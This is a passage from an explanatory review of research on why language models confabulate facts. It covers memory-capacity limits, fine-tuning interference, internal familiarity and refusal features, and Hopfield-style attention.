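
- Every fact gets the same score, *x*\*.
- A share *q* = 2⁻ᴿ of non-facts also gets *x*\*.
- All other non-facts get 0.

Middling scores for non-facts disappear because they waste information. If no fact gets a score of 0.4, any claim with that score must be false, and the model can lower the claim's score to 0 without using more memory. The only non-facts that keep a positive score are those the model can't distinguish from facts. Guo and Li call this shared score a "hallucination channel". Any threshold that accepts the facts also accepts these false claims.

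The model could also save memory by forgetting some facts, but this would greatly increase its log-loss. Suppose training weighs facts and non-facts equally, and the model has 10,000 bits for its 1,000 facts. If it follows the optimal pattern, the average loss on facts plus the average loss on non-facts is about 0.008. If it uses all its memory on 500 facts and can't distinguish the other 500 from ordinary non-facts, the total is at least 0.95, more than a hundred times as much.

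How high *x*\* is depends on training. If *w* is the weight of facts relative to non-facts, the loss is lowest at

*x*\* = *w*/(*w* + *q*)

When training gives facts and non-facts equal weight, at 10 bits per fact, the shared confidence is 99.9%. If training instead matches the proportions in the universe, with a million non-facts for every fact, the confidence is only 0.1%, which is the share of accepted claims that are true. The same false claims get through in both cases. The 99.9% confidence is well calibrated for the balanced training mix but far too high for a user who asks about strangers. The theorem therefore explains why some false claims look just like facts, but the confidence in them is high only if facts are much more common in training than among plausible claims.

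Forgetting looks far better if the only thing that matters is how many accepted claims are true. A model that keeps just 500 of the facts can spend 20 bits on each. It then accepts about 950 false claims instead of 977,000. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, a follow-up, give a general limit for a model that accepts a share *α* of the facts. In bits, its false-positive rate is at least

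2^(−(*R* + *h*(*α*))/*α*)

where *h*(*α*) = −*α* log₂ *α* − (1 − *α*) log₂(1 − *α*). For *R* = 10 and *α* = 0.5, that is about one in four million, or 240 false claims in a billion, and Guo and Li describe a type of filter that can reach this rate. About two thirds of the claims it accepts are then true. The limit never reaches zero, but a model that forgets half its facts is much more trustworthy about the rest.

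Guo and Li's theorem on accept-or-reject decisions allows for this trade-off. Their claim that the best strategy is "not to abstain or forget" depends on log-loss, which penalises a forgotten fact heavily. Developers who want fewer confabulations could choose a different balance, as with the threshold in Hopfield's network, but the model would then withhold some facts it could have given.

### Random strings, made-up numbers and real books

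Guo and Li tested the predicted pattern on small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. They picked 15,145 random strings of 15 letters as the facts and trained models to tell them from other random strings, the non-facts. Each training step used all the facts and an equal number of new non-facts. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Guo and Li trained each size with four weights on the facts, ranging from a quarter to eight times the weight on non-facts. They compared the scores of the facts with those of 200,000 random non-facts.

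Most non-facts scored near zero, but some scored as high as the facts. The overlap was clearest when the facts' scores were close together. For the model with one parameter per fact, the scores came close to the pattern the theorem predicts from the model's losses. The score distributions carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for the same losses.

In one run that weighted facts and non-facts equally, the losses corresponded to a minimum of 1.6 bits of memory per fact. With that much memory, an ideal system gives about a third of all random strings the same score as the facts. Putting more weight on facts improved recall but sharply increased false positives, so Guo and Li suggest that training should emphasise rejecting non-facts.

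They also reduced the number of possible strings until facts made up 30% of them. The pattern survived, although the models then used 40–45% more information than the minimum. (The paper gives the facts' share in its main experiment as about 0.003, which is far too high for 15,145 strings out of 26¹⁵.)

The second experiment used Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. Guo and Li froze its weights and trained only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA. In some runs the 10,000 facts were random 13-digit numbers, and in others they were real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, from the Open Library catalogue. Each false ISBN began with four digits from a real one and had a valid check digit, so the model could not reject it by its format.

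| Facts | Trainable weights | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random 13-digit numbers | 208,896 | 4 |
| ISBNs | 208,896 | 4 |
| ISBNs | 104,448 | 4 |

False numbers again had scores as high as true ones. In all 12 runs, the model used 14–22% more information than the minimum. What Qwen had learned about ISBNs in pretraining did not improve this result. Training settled faster than from scratch, but the balance between memory and errors was about the same as for random numbers.

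Both experiments trained models to judge claims, whereas a chatbot mostly writes them. The theorem still applies to a chatbot, because its sentences can be sorted into ones it would assert and ones it would not, and the theorem limits how well any such sorting can work. But the experiments do not show that ordinary training on text, which contains few examples labelled as false, produces the same scores.

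### Missing facts and blurred facts

Other researchers had already linked hallucination to compression. Training squeezes a huge body of text into a much smaller set of weights, so some detail is lost. *Do You Remember?* (2026) states this idea most broadly, attributing hallucination in every kind of generative AI to lossy compression followed by decompression. Guo and Li object that this doesn't explain why the errors take the form they do, since a model that has lost a fact could just as well answer that it doesn't know. Their theorem gives a reason why the model accepts false claims instead, at least under log-loss.

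Guo and Li's result also differs from the singleton bound, which concerns calibrated models and facts missing from the training text. They assume that no facts are missing and do not require the model to be calibrated. In practice, a chatbot's training text may not mention a person, and the chatbot may also lack the memory to identify the name as unfamiliar.

Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, combine missing facts and limited memory in a single formula. They imagine *N* questions with *K* possible answers each. The model sees the answers to *M* of the questions, stores what it can in *B* bits, and has to answer all of them. Its error rate is at least

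(*M*/*N*) *δ*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*)(1 − 1/*K*)

Here *δ*(*r*) is the lowest possible error rate on answers the model has stored with *r* bits each. The first part of the formula covers facts the model has seen but stored imperfectly, and the second covers guesses about facts it has never seen. With ten possible answers, perfect storage takes 3.3 bits per answer. The paper works through an example with 5,000 questions and 160 bits of memory.

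| Answers seen | Bits per answer seen | Lowest error on those answers | Lowest error on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.2 | 1% | 89.1% |
| 500 | 0.32 | 65% | 87.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 79% | 85.5% |

When the model has more answers to store, it gets more of them wrong, but its overall error rate falls. A model therefore scores better on average by remembering many facts badly than by remembering a few well. In this set-up the model can't abstain, and Wang and colleagues assume that it can identify the questions it has studied without using any memory. Storing that information would leave less memory for the answers.

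To test the formula, the researchers taught language models to link random names to digits from 0 to 9. They varied the number of names and, for Qwen3-8B, the number of trainable weights added to the model. As the number of names grew, the models made more errors on names they had studied, until they did little better than guessing. Adding more weights delayed the decline. The models began to fail on reworded questions earlier than on direct ones, so a model may store a fact well enough to answer one phrasing but not another. Error rates on names the models had never studied stayed near 90%, as expected from guessing among ten digits.

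### Do large models run short of memory?

Commercial language models seem far too big for limited memory to matter. In controlled experiments, transformers store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 200 billion facts of 10 bits each.

Guo and Li reply that only a small part of this capacity is available for random facts. Common training methods discourage pure memorisation, because a model that memorises its examples tends to do worse on new text. Grammar and other regular patterns also take up memory that could hold random facts. Because these patterns occur everywhere, learning them lowers the training loss much more than learning one person's birthday does, so the model learns them first. In the Qwen experiment, the added weights stored only about 0.17 to 0.27 bits per parameter, around a tenth of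 what the small transformers stored. Usable memory can therefore fall far below the parameter count, though small additions to a frozen model are an unusually constrained case.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence for the order of learning in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*. In their theory, a model of limited size learns grammar first and then learns facts in order of frequency. It invents answers about facts that are rarer than a threshold, which depends on the model's size. They trained models of various sizes on made-up biographies and found such thresholds. Guo and Li report that the largest of these models, with about 253 million parameters, reached only about 40% accuracy on people who appeared four times in training. A model with 7.2 million parameters got almost all of them wrong, though its sentences were perfectly grammatical. A fact can appear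 several times and still be too rare for a model to learn.

Xu and colleagues tested whether rules compete with facts for memory. They trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on family-tree-like facts and on conclusions that follow from them. For example, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. For each model, they set the acceptance threshold just low enough to accept every true fact, then counted how many false claims it also accepted. They kept the number of training facts the same but varied the number of rules from 16 to 6,400. Models of the same size generally accepted more false claims when they had 6,400 rules to learn. The increase was smaller in larger models. These results are consistent with rules and facts sharing a limited memory, but the experiment did not measure how much each used.

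For real chatbots, the best evidence comes from Li (2026), *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, which tests models on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university, was one of the examples that led to the test. In May 2024, GPT-4o knew the contest existed but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed 19 real ones.

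Among 93 models whose size is public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, larger models answered more of the questions. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Li also found that for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted scores better than the number used per token, as one would expect if the limit is storage.

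Newer models answered no more questions correctly than older ones of the same size. The share of correct answers rose by 0.0013 a month, too little to distinguish from zero, whereas progress on reasoning tests had suggested a rise of 0.0129. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name both the field and one real work of a researcher with 10 to 50 citations.

These results suggest that obscure facts remain hard to store even in the largest models. They don't prove that memory is the only limit, since developers usually train larger models on more text. Li gave no penalty for wrong answers, so the scores measure how much the models recall but not how many false claims they accept. Nobody has measured how many bits a commercial model uses to store birthdays or book titles, and without that number the theorem can't predict its error rate.

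### Facts outside the model

The assumptions of perfect data and a closed world make a model's task easier than it is in practice, because real training text contains mistakes and leaves things out. The assumption that facts are random makes the task harder, because many real facts are partly predictable. A Norwegian is more likely to live in Oslo than in Lima, for instance, so the model needs fewer bits to store the person's town. But predictability also makes some false claims harder to reject, as with the false ISBNs. The model can reject "Lima" using little memory, but it still has the harder job of choosing between Oslo and Bergen.

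Memory stops being the limit if the model can look facts up. Guo and Li say this is why retrieval, which supplies a model with outside documents, reduces hallucination. The model's weights then only have to do a first check, as Chrome's filter did, and an outside source does the full check. But the full check has to include answers the model is confident about. A model that looks things up only when its confidence is low will miss false claims that have the same confidence score as its facts.

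## How language models learn facts and recognise what they know

The limits from singletons and memory apply to any model, regardless of how it works internally. They don't explain when a network starts to invent answers, or why it may decline to answer about one unfamiliar person but invent a biography for another. Researchers have studied these questions by controlling all of a small model's training data and by changing the internal activity of trained models.

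### People who exist only in training data

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained language models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six random attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. James Frida Zhu, for example, comes from Shanghai, has a degree in statistics and lives in Cairo. A program wrote the biographies by filling in sentence templates and shuffling the sentences. The design comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2023), which used 100,000 such people. Because the attributes are random, a model can get them right only by storing them. Zucchet and colleagues also held back some templates for each person to use in the test, so memorising whole sentences would not help.

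The main model, a transformer with 44 million parameters, learned in three phases. In the first, very short phase, it learned which values each attribute can take and how common they are. It could then complete a sentence about someone's education with a university, but not the right one. In the second phase, its predictions did not improve for a long time. In the third, it began to link names to attributes.

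The plateau lasted almost in proportion to the number of people, and the model was still learning during it. A transformer is a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention carries information from earlier words to later ones, while the feed-forward part processes each position separately and works much like a store of facts. To predict Zhu's employer, the model has to attend to the name "James Frida Zhu" and not just to the words "currently works for". To test whether the model was learning to do this during the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues saved its attention patterns at various points and imposed them on new models learning from scratch. New models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau.

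The researchers also tested the model on people it had never read about. The best it can do for these strangers is to give each value a probability that matches how common it is, as it learned to do in the first phase. Suppose there are 100 equally common universities. A model that gives each of them 1% has a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.6, on every stranger. If it puts 90% on one university and divides the rest equally among the others, its average loss on strangers rises to 6.8, because that university is wrong 99 times in 100. A loss above the 4.6 baseline therefore shows that the model has unfounded confidence.

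The model's loss on people absent from its training data rose above this kind of baseline just as it began to recall facts about the people it was trained on. Until then it had treated all names alike. Afterwards it confidently assigned false attributes to unfamiliar people, though less confidently than it assigned attributes to people in the training data.

The calibrated model in the singleton argument would instead spread its guesses evenly when asked about unfamiliar people. The difference probably arises because, by the third phase, the model being trained has already seen nearly every name in its training data. Training then rarely penalises confidence about unfamiliar people, and the model uses the same recall process for new names that works for familiar ones.

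### New facts that damage old ones

Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, which means they trained it further, on a smaller set of biographies that described only new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of what it had learned about the original people and had learned very little about the new ones. The loss was greater when there were more new people. Longer training eventually taught it the new facts. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped restore the old facts but did not prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people caused no such damage, so further training was not harmful in itself.

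The attention patterns hardly changed during the collapse, and a tiny network with no attention, trained on a simple memory task, declined in much the same way. The damage therefore seems to occur in the feed-forward parts, where new facts disturb old ones much as exaggerated learning mixed up DISCERN's stories.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that new facts can harm a much larger model. They first tested which facts their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time collecting its most likely answer and 16 random samples. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. For instance, the model placed a town called Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never in Hubbard County.

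They then fine-tuned copies of the model on questions and answers of a single type. The table gives the percentage of test questions each copy got right, at its best point in training and after 50 passes through the examples.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Best-known facts, best point | Best-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
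| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Only random samples ever right | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 passes through unknown facts, the model failed on nearly half of the questions it had reliably answered before, though none of them concerned the new facts. Training on the half-known facts in the second row gave the best overall results, apparently because it helped the model recall others like them.

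The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so most of the harm came late. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their mixed training sets:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *k* − 8.3 × *u*

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has fitted, and *u* is the share made up of unknown facts it has fitted. If half the examples are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has fitted only the known half. Accuracy drops to 36.4% if training goes on until the model has fitted everything. Stopping early avoids most of the damage, and so does removing the unknown facts beforehand.

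Before this experiment, a common explanation was that if such training includes facts the model lacks, the model learns a habit of asserting things without any basis. Later research supports this only in part. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes how fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers to unfamiliar training examples, which supports the explanation. It also describes how newly learned answers become more probable even in contexts where they are irrelevant, which points to a different explanation.

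*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared the habit explanation with two others, a shortage of capacity and interference between facts. Interference was a main cause, and the model forgot more when its representations of the facts overlapped more. An associative-memory model accounted for this pattern, which is consistent with Hopfield's networks, where similar names made a false memory more stable. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage by training the model to stay close to its own earlier predictions while it learned. Freezing some of its weights also worked when the model had to learn only a task and no new facts.

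The habit still seems to matter for people the model never learned about. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) edited 3,468 human-written answers to fit the knowledge of the model that would be trained on them. Another model wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the model under study answered each question twice. A claim stayed if at least two questions got a matching answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. About 79% of the claims passed. A rewriting program removed the rest, or replaced the whole answer with a refusal if too little was left.

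The researchers then asked for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. Qwen 3 4B refused four times when fine-tuned on the original answers and 252 times when fine-tuned on the edited ones. Claims that the pages supported fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Based on the percentages in the paper, unsupported claims fell by nearly four fifths, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Almost all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary version had made things up.

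Some of this improvement may come from the refusals in the edited answers, which gave the model examples to copy. Gekhman's and Kaplan's teams mainly studied facts the model had known before fine-tuning, whereas many of these 500 people were obscure. The lost facts may be due to interference, and the invented biographies to a habit of answering.

### A default that familiar names switch off

A model that has learned to abstain still needs a way to tell which questions to leave unanswered. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. When they gave the model the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" to continue, it wrote "Pickleball", but when they asked it in a chat format which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could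 find no record of such a sports figure.

To trace the difference, the researchers used 30 million features to build a substitute for part of the model. A feature is a pattern of activity that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a word, a topic or a person. They used the substitute to map which features affected the answer, then tested the map by strengthening or weakening those features in the real model.

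According to their account, abstention is the default. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question. A name also activates "unfamiliar name" features, which add to the tendency to abstain unless something suppresses them. The word "sport" activates features that favour the name of a sport. For Batkin, the features that favour abstaining outweigh those that favour naming a sport.

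In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the name Michael Jordan activates features specific to the basketball player. These activate "known answer" features, which inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Hopfield's network reached its "not familiar" state when nothing drove its units strongly enough, whereas the "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are active unless recognition inhibits them.

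The arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model replied that it could not name one with confidence. Karpathy's name weakly activated several of the "known answer" features, while Batson's activated none.

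| Query | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Strengthen "known answer" | Names an apparently random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes replies "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Jordan's sport | Strengthen "unfamiliar name" | Does not abstain |
| A paper by Batson | Strengthen "known answer" | Invents a paper |
| A paper by Karpathy | Weaken "known answer" substantially | Eventually abstains |

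A lack of data explains why the model couldn't name a real paper by either researcher, but not why it responded differently to the two. It gave a false answer about Karpathy because the features that recognise a familiar person also served as a signal that the model had the answer. More training text about Karpathy could make this worse if it made his name more familiar without supplying the titles of any papers.

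Errors of this kind may also be harder to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly while still answering those they had got right. Models trained on errors unconnected with what they had learned about the subject also refused new questions that led to errors of the same type. But they refused only 28% of the questions where the error drew on real associations with the subject, as it presumably did for Karpathy. Training directly on errors of that second type raised the figure only to 33%. The internal activity behind these errors varied too much from one subject to the next for the models to learn a general rule.

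The map explains only part of the behaviour, even in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The third row of the table contradicts the simplest version of the account, in which "unfamiliar name" features should have been enough to cause a refusal. The changes that worked had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published selected successes. The account also fits Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case badly, because his name should have been unfamiliar and a model with a strong default to refuse would have done so.

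### Other models recognise names, but few abstain

The part of the account about familiarity is well supported. Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had published similar findings for other models in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the middle layers they found one feature that responded to known items of all four types and another that responded to unknown ones. The second was active for the made-up player "Michael Joordan" and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine".

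Strengthening the unknown-item feature made the smaller Gemma 2 refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown items. When the researchers altered the weights so the model could no longer produce this feature, it refused much less often. The feature also affected recall by weakening the attention that carries facts from a name to the end of the question, the kind of link that Zucchet's models formed during their plateau. The effects were similar but smaller in the larger Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

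Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the version of Gemma that had only been pretrained, yet changing them affected refusals in the chat version. Apparently, pretraining produced a signal for familiarity and post-training connected it to refusal.

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) studied twelve models from four families, using 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 made-up ones. A simple classifier used each model's activity at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. In the largest model of each family, it ranked a real name above a made-up one 86–93% of the time. A classifier given only the spelling did so at most 79% of the time.

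Three of these four models never abstained in 1,600 answers each. One of them, Qwen3-14B, was right only 16% of the time even about the most popular tenth of the real names. How often the fourth, Gemma-4-12B, abstained depended on the topic as well as on familiarity. It abstained 52–64% of the time for real people but 3% for cities.

Brzezinka then changed the familiarity signal in Gemma-4-12B while the model answered questions about athletes. Pushing it towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it the other way cut refusals about obscure and made-up athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of them instead. Random changes of the same size produced no refusals and tended to garble the text. These results come from one model and from groups of 42 athletes, which Brzezinka also used to find the signal. Because Brzezinka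 applied the change at every step of the answer, the experiment shows that the signal can control refusals, but not that the model normally uses it that way.

The other part of Anthropic's account, the default to abstain, has a rival. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their questions had no definite answer or came with passages that lacked the necessary information. For each question they compared two scores just before the model wrote its first token:

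Δ = *z*(best token that begins an answer) − *z*(best token that begins an abstention)

On one unanswerable question, a version of Qwen had a Δ of 3.25, which made it about 26 times (e^3.25) as likely to begin with the answering token as with the abstaining one. The sign of Δ matched whether the models went on to answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases. Δ was lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models did distinguish between them, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

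Every layer adds something to Δ, so Nguyen and colleagues could follow it through the network. On average, Δ rose over the first 80% of the layers, even when the model ended up abstaining. The push towards abstention came only after that, and it was often too weak to outweigh the earlier rise. This suggests that these models are biased towards answering from the start and that later layers sometimes correct the bias, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to be biased towards abstention until it recognised something.

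Removing the parts labelled as promoting an answer mostly made the models answer more, which complicates the rival picture. It turned 31.7% of decisions from abstention to an answer and 3.4% the other way. The label may be misleading, because it compares a part's effect on two types of question. Suppose a part lowers Δ by 1 when a question is answerable and by 3 when it is not. It counts as promoting an answer because it lowers Δ less for answerable questions, yet removing it makes an answer more likely for both types.

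The two accounts may also describe different results of post-training. Nguyen and colleagues did not examine Claude, and they tested missing information rather than unfamiliar names. They found that a small classifier using the separate contributions, rather than their sum as the model does, raised the accuracy of the choice between answering and abstaining from 69% to 81%. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions.

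### Facts that are stored but don't come out

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the key detail and had it supply the rest. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two about where Oasis first played and two about who first played at the Boardwalk.

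By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them when they had to answer directly. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, since one successful completion counted as storage while recall required success on all four questions. The passage may also have helped the models guess. But rarity affected recall much more than storage, even though the definitions were the same for rare and popular facts.

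| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the most-viewed pages | Facts from the least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 84.6% | 63.3% |

When models built to reason in writing did so before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly. They recovered only 5–20% of the facts that they had not stored, so reasoning probably did more than give them extra chances to guess.

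Facts from Wikipedia are fairly prominent, so these results don't contradict the evidence that large models run short of memory for obscure facts. But they suggest that tests such as Li's, which count correct answers, may class some stored facts as missing.

Recall can also fail because a question brings up a competing fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues asked models to choose which of two scientists with similar careers matched a description. The description fitted both except for one decisive detail. For example, a model might have to choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein when the description is of a physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The researchers also asked about the decisive detail separately for each scientist. The table covers 2,925 questions, with web search turned off.

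| Model | Wrong choices | Wrong choices when both separate answers were right | Share of wrong choices with both separate answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
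| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80% |

In most rows, more than half of the wrong choices came from models that had the relevant facts about both scientists. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors, and the worst made 3.4%. The models could compare the scientists, but they often failed to bring the decisive fact to bear when they had to recall it themselves. (Gemini's low error rate needs caution, because a Gemini model helped to write the questions.)

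Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to associations that are common in training text. "Special relativity" appears with Einstein so often that the link can outweigh the word "not". They prove that the more common association prevails if it is frequent enough, but they assume that the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two candidates. The result depends heavily on that assumption, even though the decisive detail in the prompt is there to change that weight.

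Every configuration made fewer mistakes when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for famous people doesn't explain the errors either. Hu and colleagues suggest that the strength of a particular link matters, such as the one between a person and a prize, but they could not measure how often such links appear in the models' training data.

They also tested everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which leaves the car at home. Such mistakes are not confabulations in the sense used here, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. The errors about scientists are closer to confabulation, because the model has the fact but does not retrieve it when asked that question. However, the test about scientists doesn't measure abstention, because it asked the models to pick one of two names.

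These errors are difficult to detect from a model's uncertainty. Hu and colleagues tested several detection methods on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. Methods based on disagreement between repeated answers, or on similar signs of uncertainty, ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one only 53–58% of the time (chance would be 50%). A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles did so 98.7% of the time. The model often gave wrong answers with high confidence, so asking it again would tend to produce the same name.

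## Wrong answers as stable states in language models

When a model gives the same wrong name every time it answers a question, that name looks like an attractor, a state in which a Hopfield network settles and stays. Several researchers argued in 2026 that language models have attractors, but they disagreed about whether an invented answer is one. The comparison with Hopfield networks rests on a mathematical result about attention in transformers.

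### Attention as recall

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, showed that attention performs the same calculation as one step of recall in a modern Hopfield network. The patterns in such a network are lists of numbers that need not be +1 or −1. To update its state *x*, the network compares *x* with every stored pattern *ξ*ₛ and takes a weighted average of the patterns:

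*x*(new) = Σₛ *w*ₛ *ξ*ₛ, where *w*ₛ = exp(*β* *x*·*ξ*ₛ) / Σₜ exp(*β* *x*·*ξ*ₜ)

The product *x*·*ξ*ₛ measures how similar the state is to a pattern, and it equals the overlap when all the numbers are +1 or −1. A higher *β* gives more of the weight to the most similar pattern. No update can raise the energy, so recall settles, as it does in Hopfield's original network. One update is usually enough if the patterns are well separated. The number of random patterns the network can hold grows exponentially with the length of the patterns, whereas the original network holds about 0.14 patterns per unit. The formula for the energy is closely related to the one for idealised image generators.

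The three memories of the 16-unit network show what an update does. Transformers usually set *β* to 1 divided by the square root of the list's length, which is 0.25 for a list of 16 numbers.

| Query | Weight on "Walter, white" | Weight on "Walter, black" | Weight on "Harold, grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walter, white | 96% | 2% | 2% |
| Walter, colour units at 0 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| No overlap with any memory | 33% | 33% | 33% |

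If the query includes Walter but no colour, white and black cancel, and the update returns Walter with a faint trace of grey. A query that resembles none of the memories returns an equal blend of all three. The weights always add up to 1, so this rule has no equivalent of Hopfield's "not familiar" state. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) describes a makeshift substitute in trained transformers. Attention runs in many parallel copies, called heads, and a head with nothing useful to contribute puts most of its weight on the first token of the text, where that weight does little harm.

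Blends of several memories are normal in language models, although *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) treats them as a defect of modern Hopfield networks. Ramsauer's team counted how many tokens made up 90% of each attention head's weight in BERT, a Google model from 2018. Most heads were blending, and many in the lower layers averaged over more than half of the text.

The result is much less relevant to invented facts than it seems. The model computes the stored patterns in the comparison from the tokens of the current text, so a question about Arve Hjalmar Holmen fills this memory with the words of the question, not with facts learned in training. Attention also makes only one update before the feed-forward part changes the output and passes it to another layer with different weights. The proof that energy never rises covers one calculation inside the model and does not show that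 the whole model settles into a stable state.

A language model stores facts from training in its weights. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI, reports that recent research describes transformers as storing associations as outer products, which multiply every number in one list by every number in another. Hopfield's storage rule also adds up such products. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), this description is sufficient for separate facts, which would include birthdays, but not for facts that depend on one another. The storage of arbitrary facts may well resemble Hopfield's, but experiments are needed to show whether recall does too.

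### Do false answers have higher energy?

In the 16-unit network, the false memory has a higher energy than the true ones. *Energy Landscapes of Truthfulness in LLM Attention*, a study presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, looked for a similar difference in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The study gave the model one true and one false answer to each of 300 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. On average, an energy calculated from the attention scores was lower for true answers, by 0.27 standard deviations of the paired differences. If those differences follow a bell curve, the true answer has the lower energy in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that combined 15 such measures ranked a true answer above a false one 66% of the time.

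The difference is real but modest. The model only read the answers rather than producing them. The false answers were also popular beliefs, which the model may have learned as thoroughly as the truth, so the experiment did not test whether invented answers can be detected from their energy.

### A default state that traps the model

A transformer represents each token at each layer as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Cherukuri and Varshney (2026) propose in *Hallucination Basins* that these states collapse towards a default when the prompt contains little the model can use. They define the default as the average hidden state over 1,000 uninformative texts, such as an empty string or "Hello". A hallucination basin is the region within a certain distance of that average. States that enter it stay there through the later layers, and the model's output no longer depends on the prompt.

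The trapping follows if every layer brings the state closer to the centre. For example, if each layer multiplies the distance by 0.8, ten layers reduce it to 11%. Cherukuri and Varshney try to derive this shrinking for cases in which attention is spread almost evenly over the text. Apart from a small correction, a layer then multiplies the distance by at most

*α* = *L*(1 + *A* + *F*)

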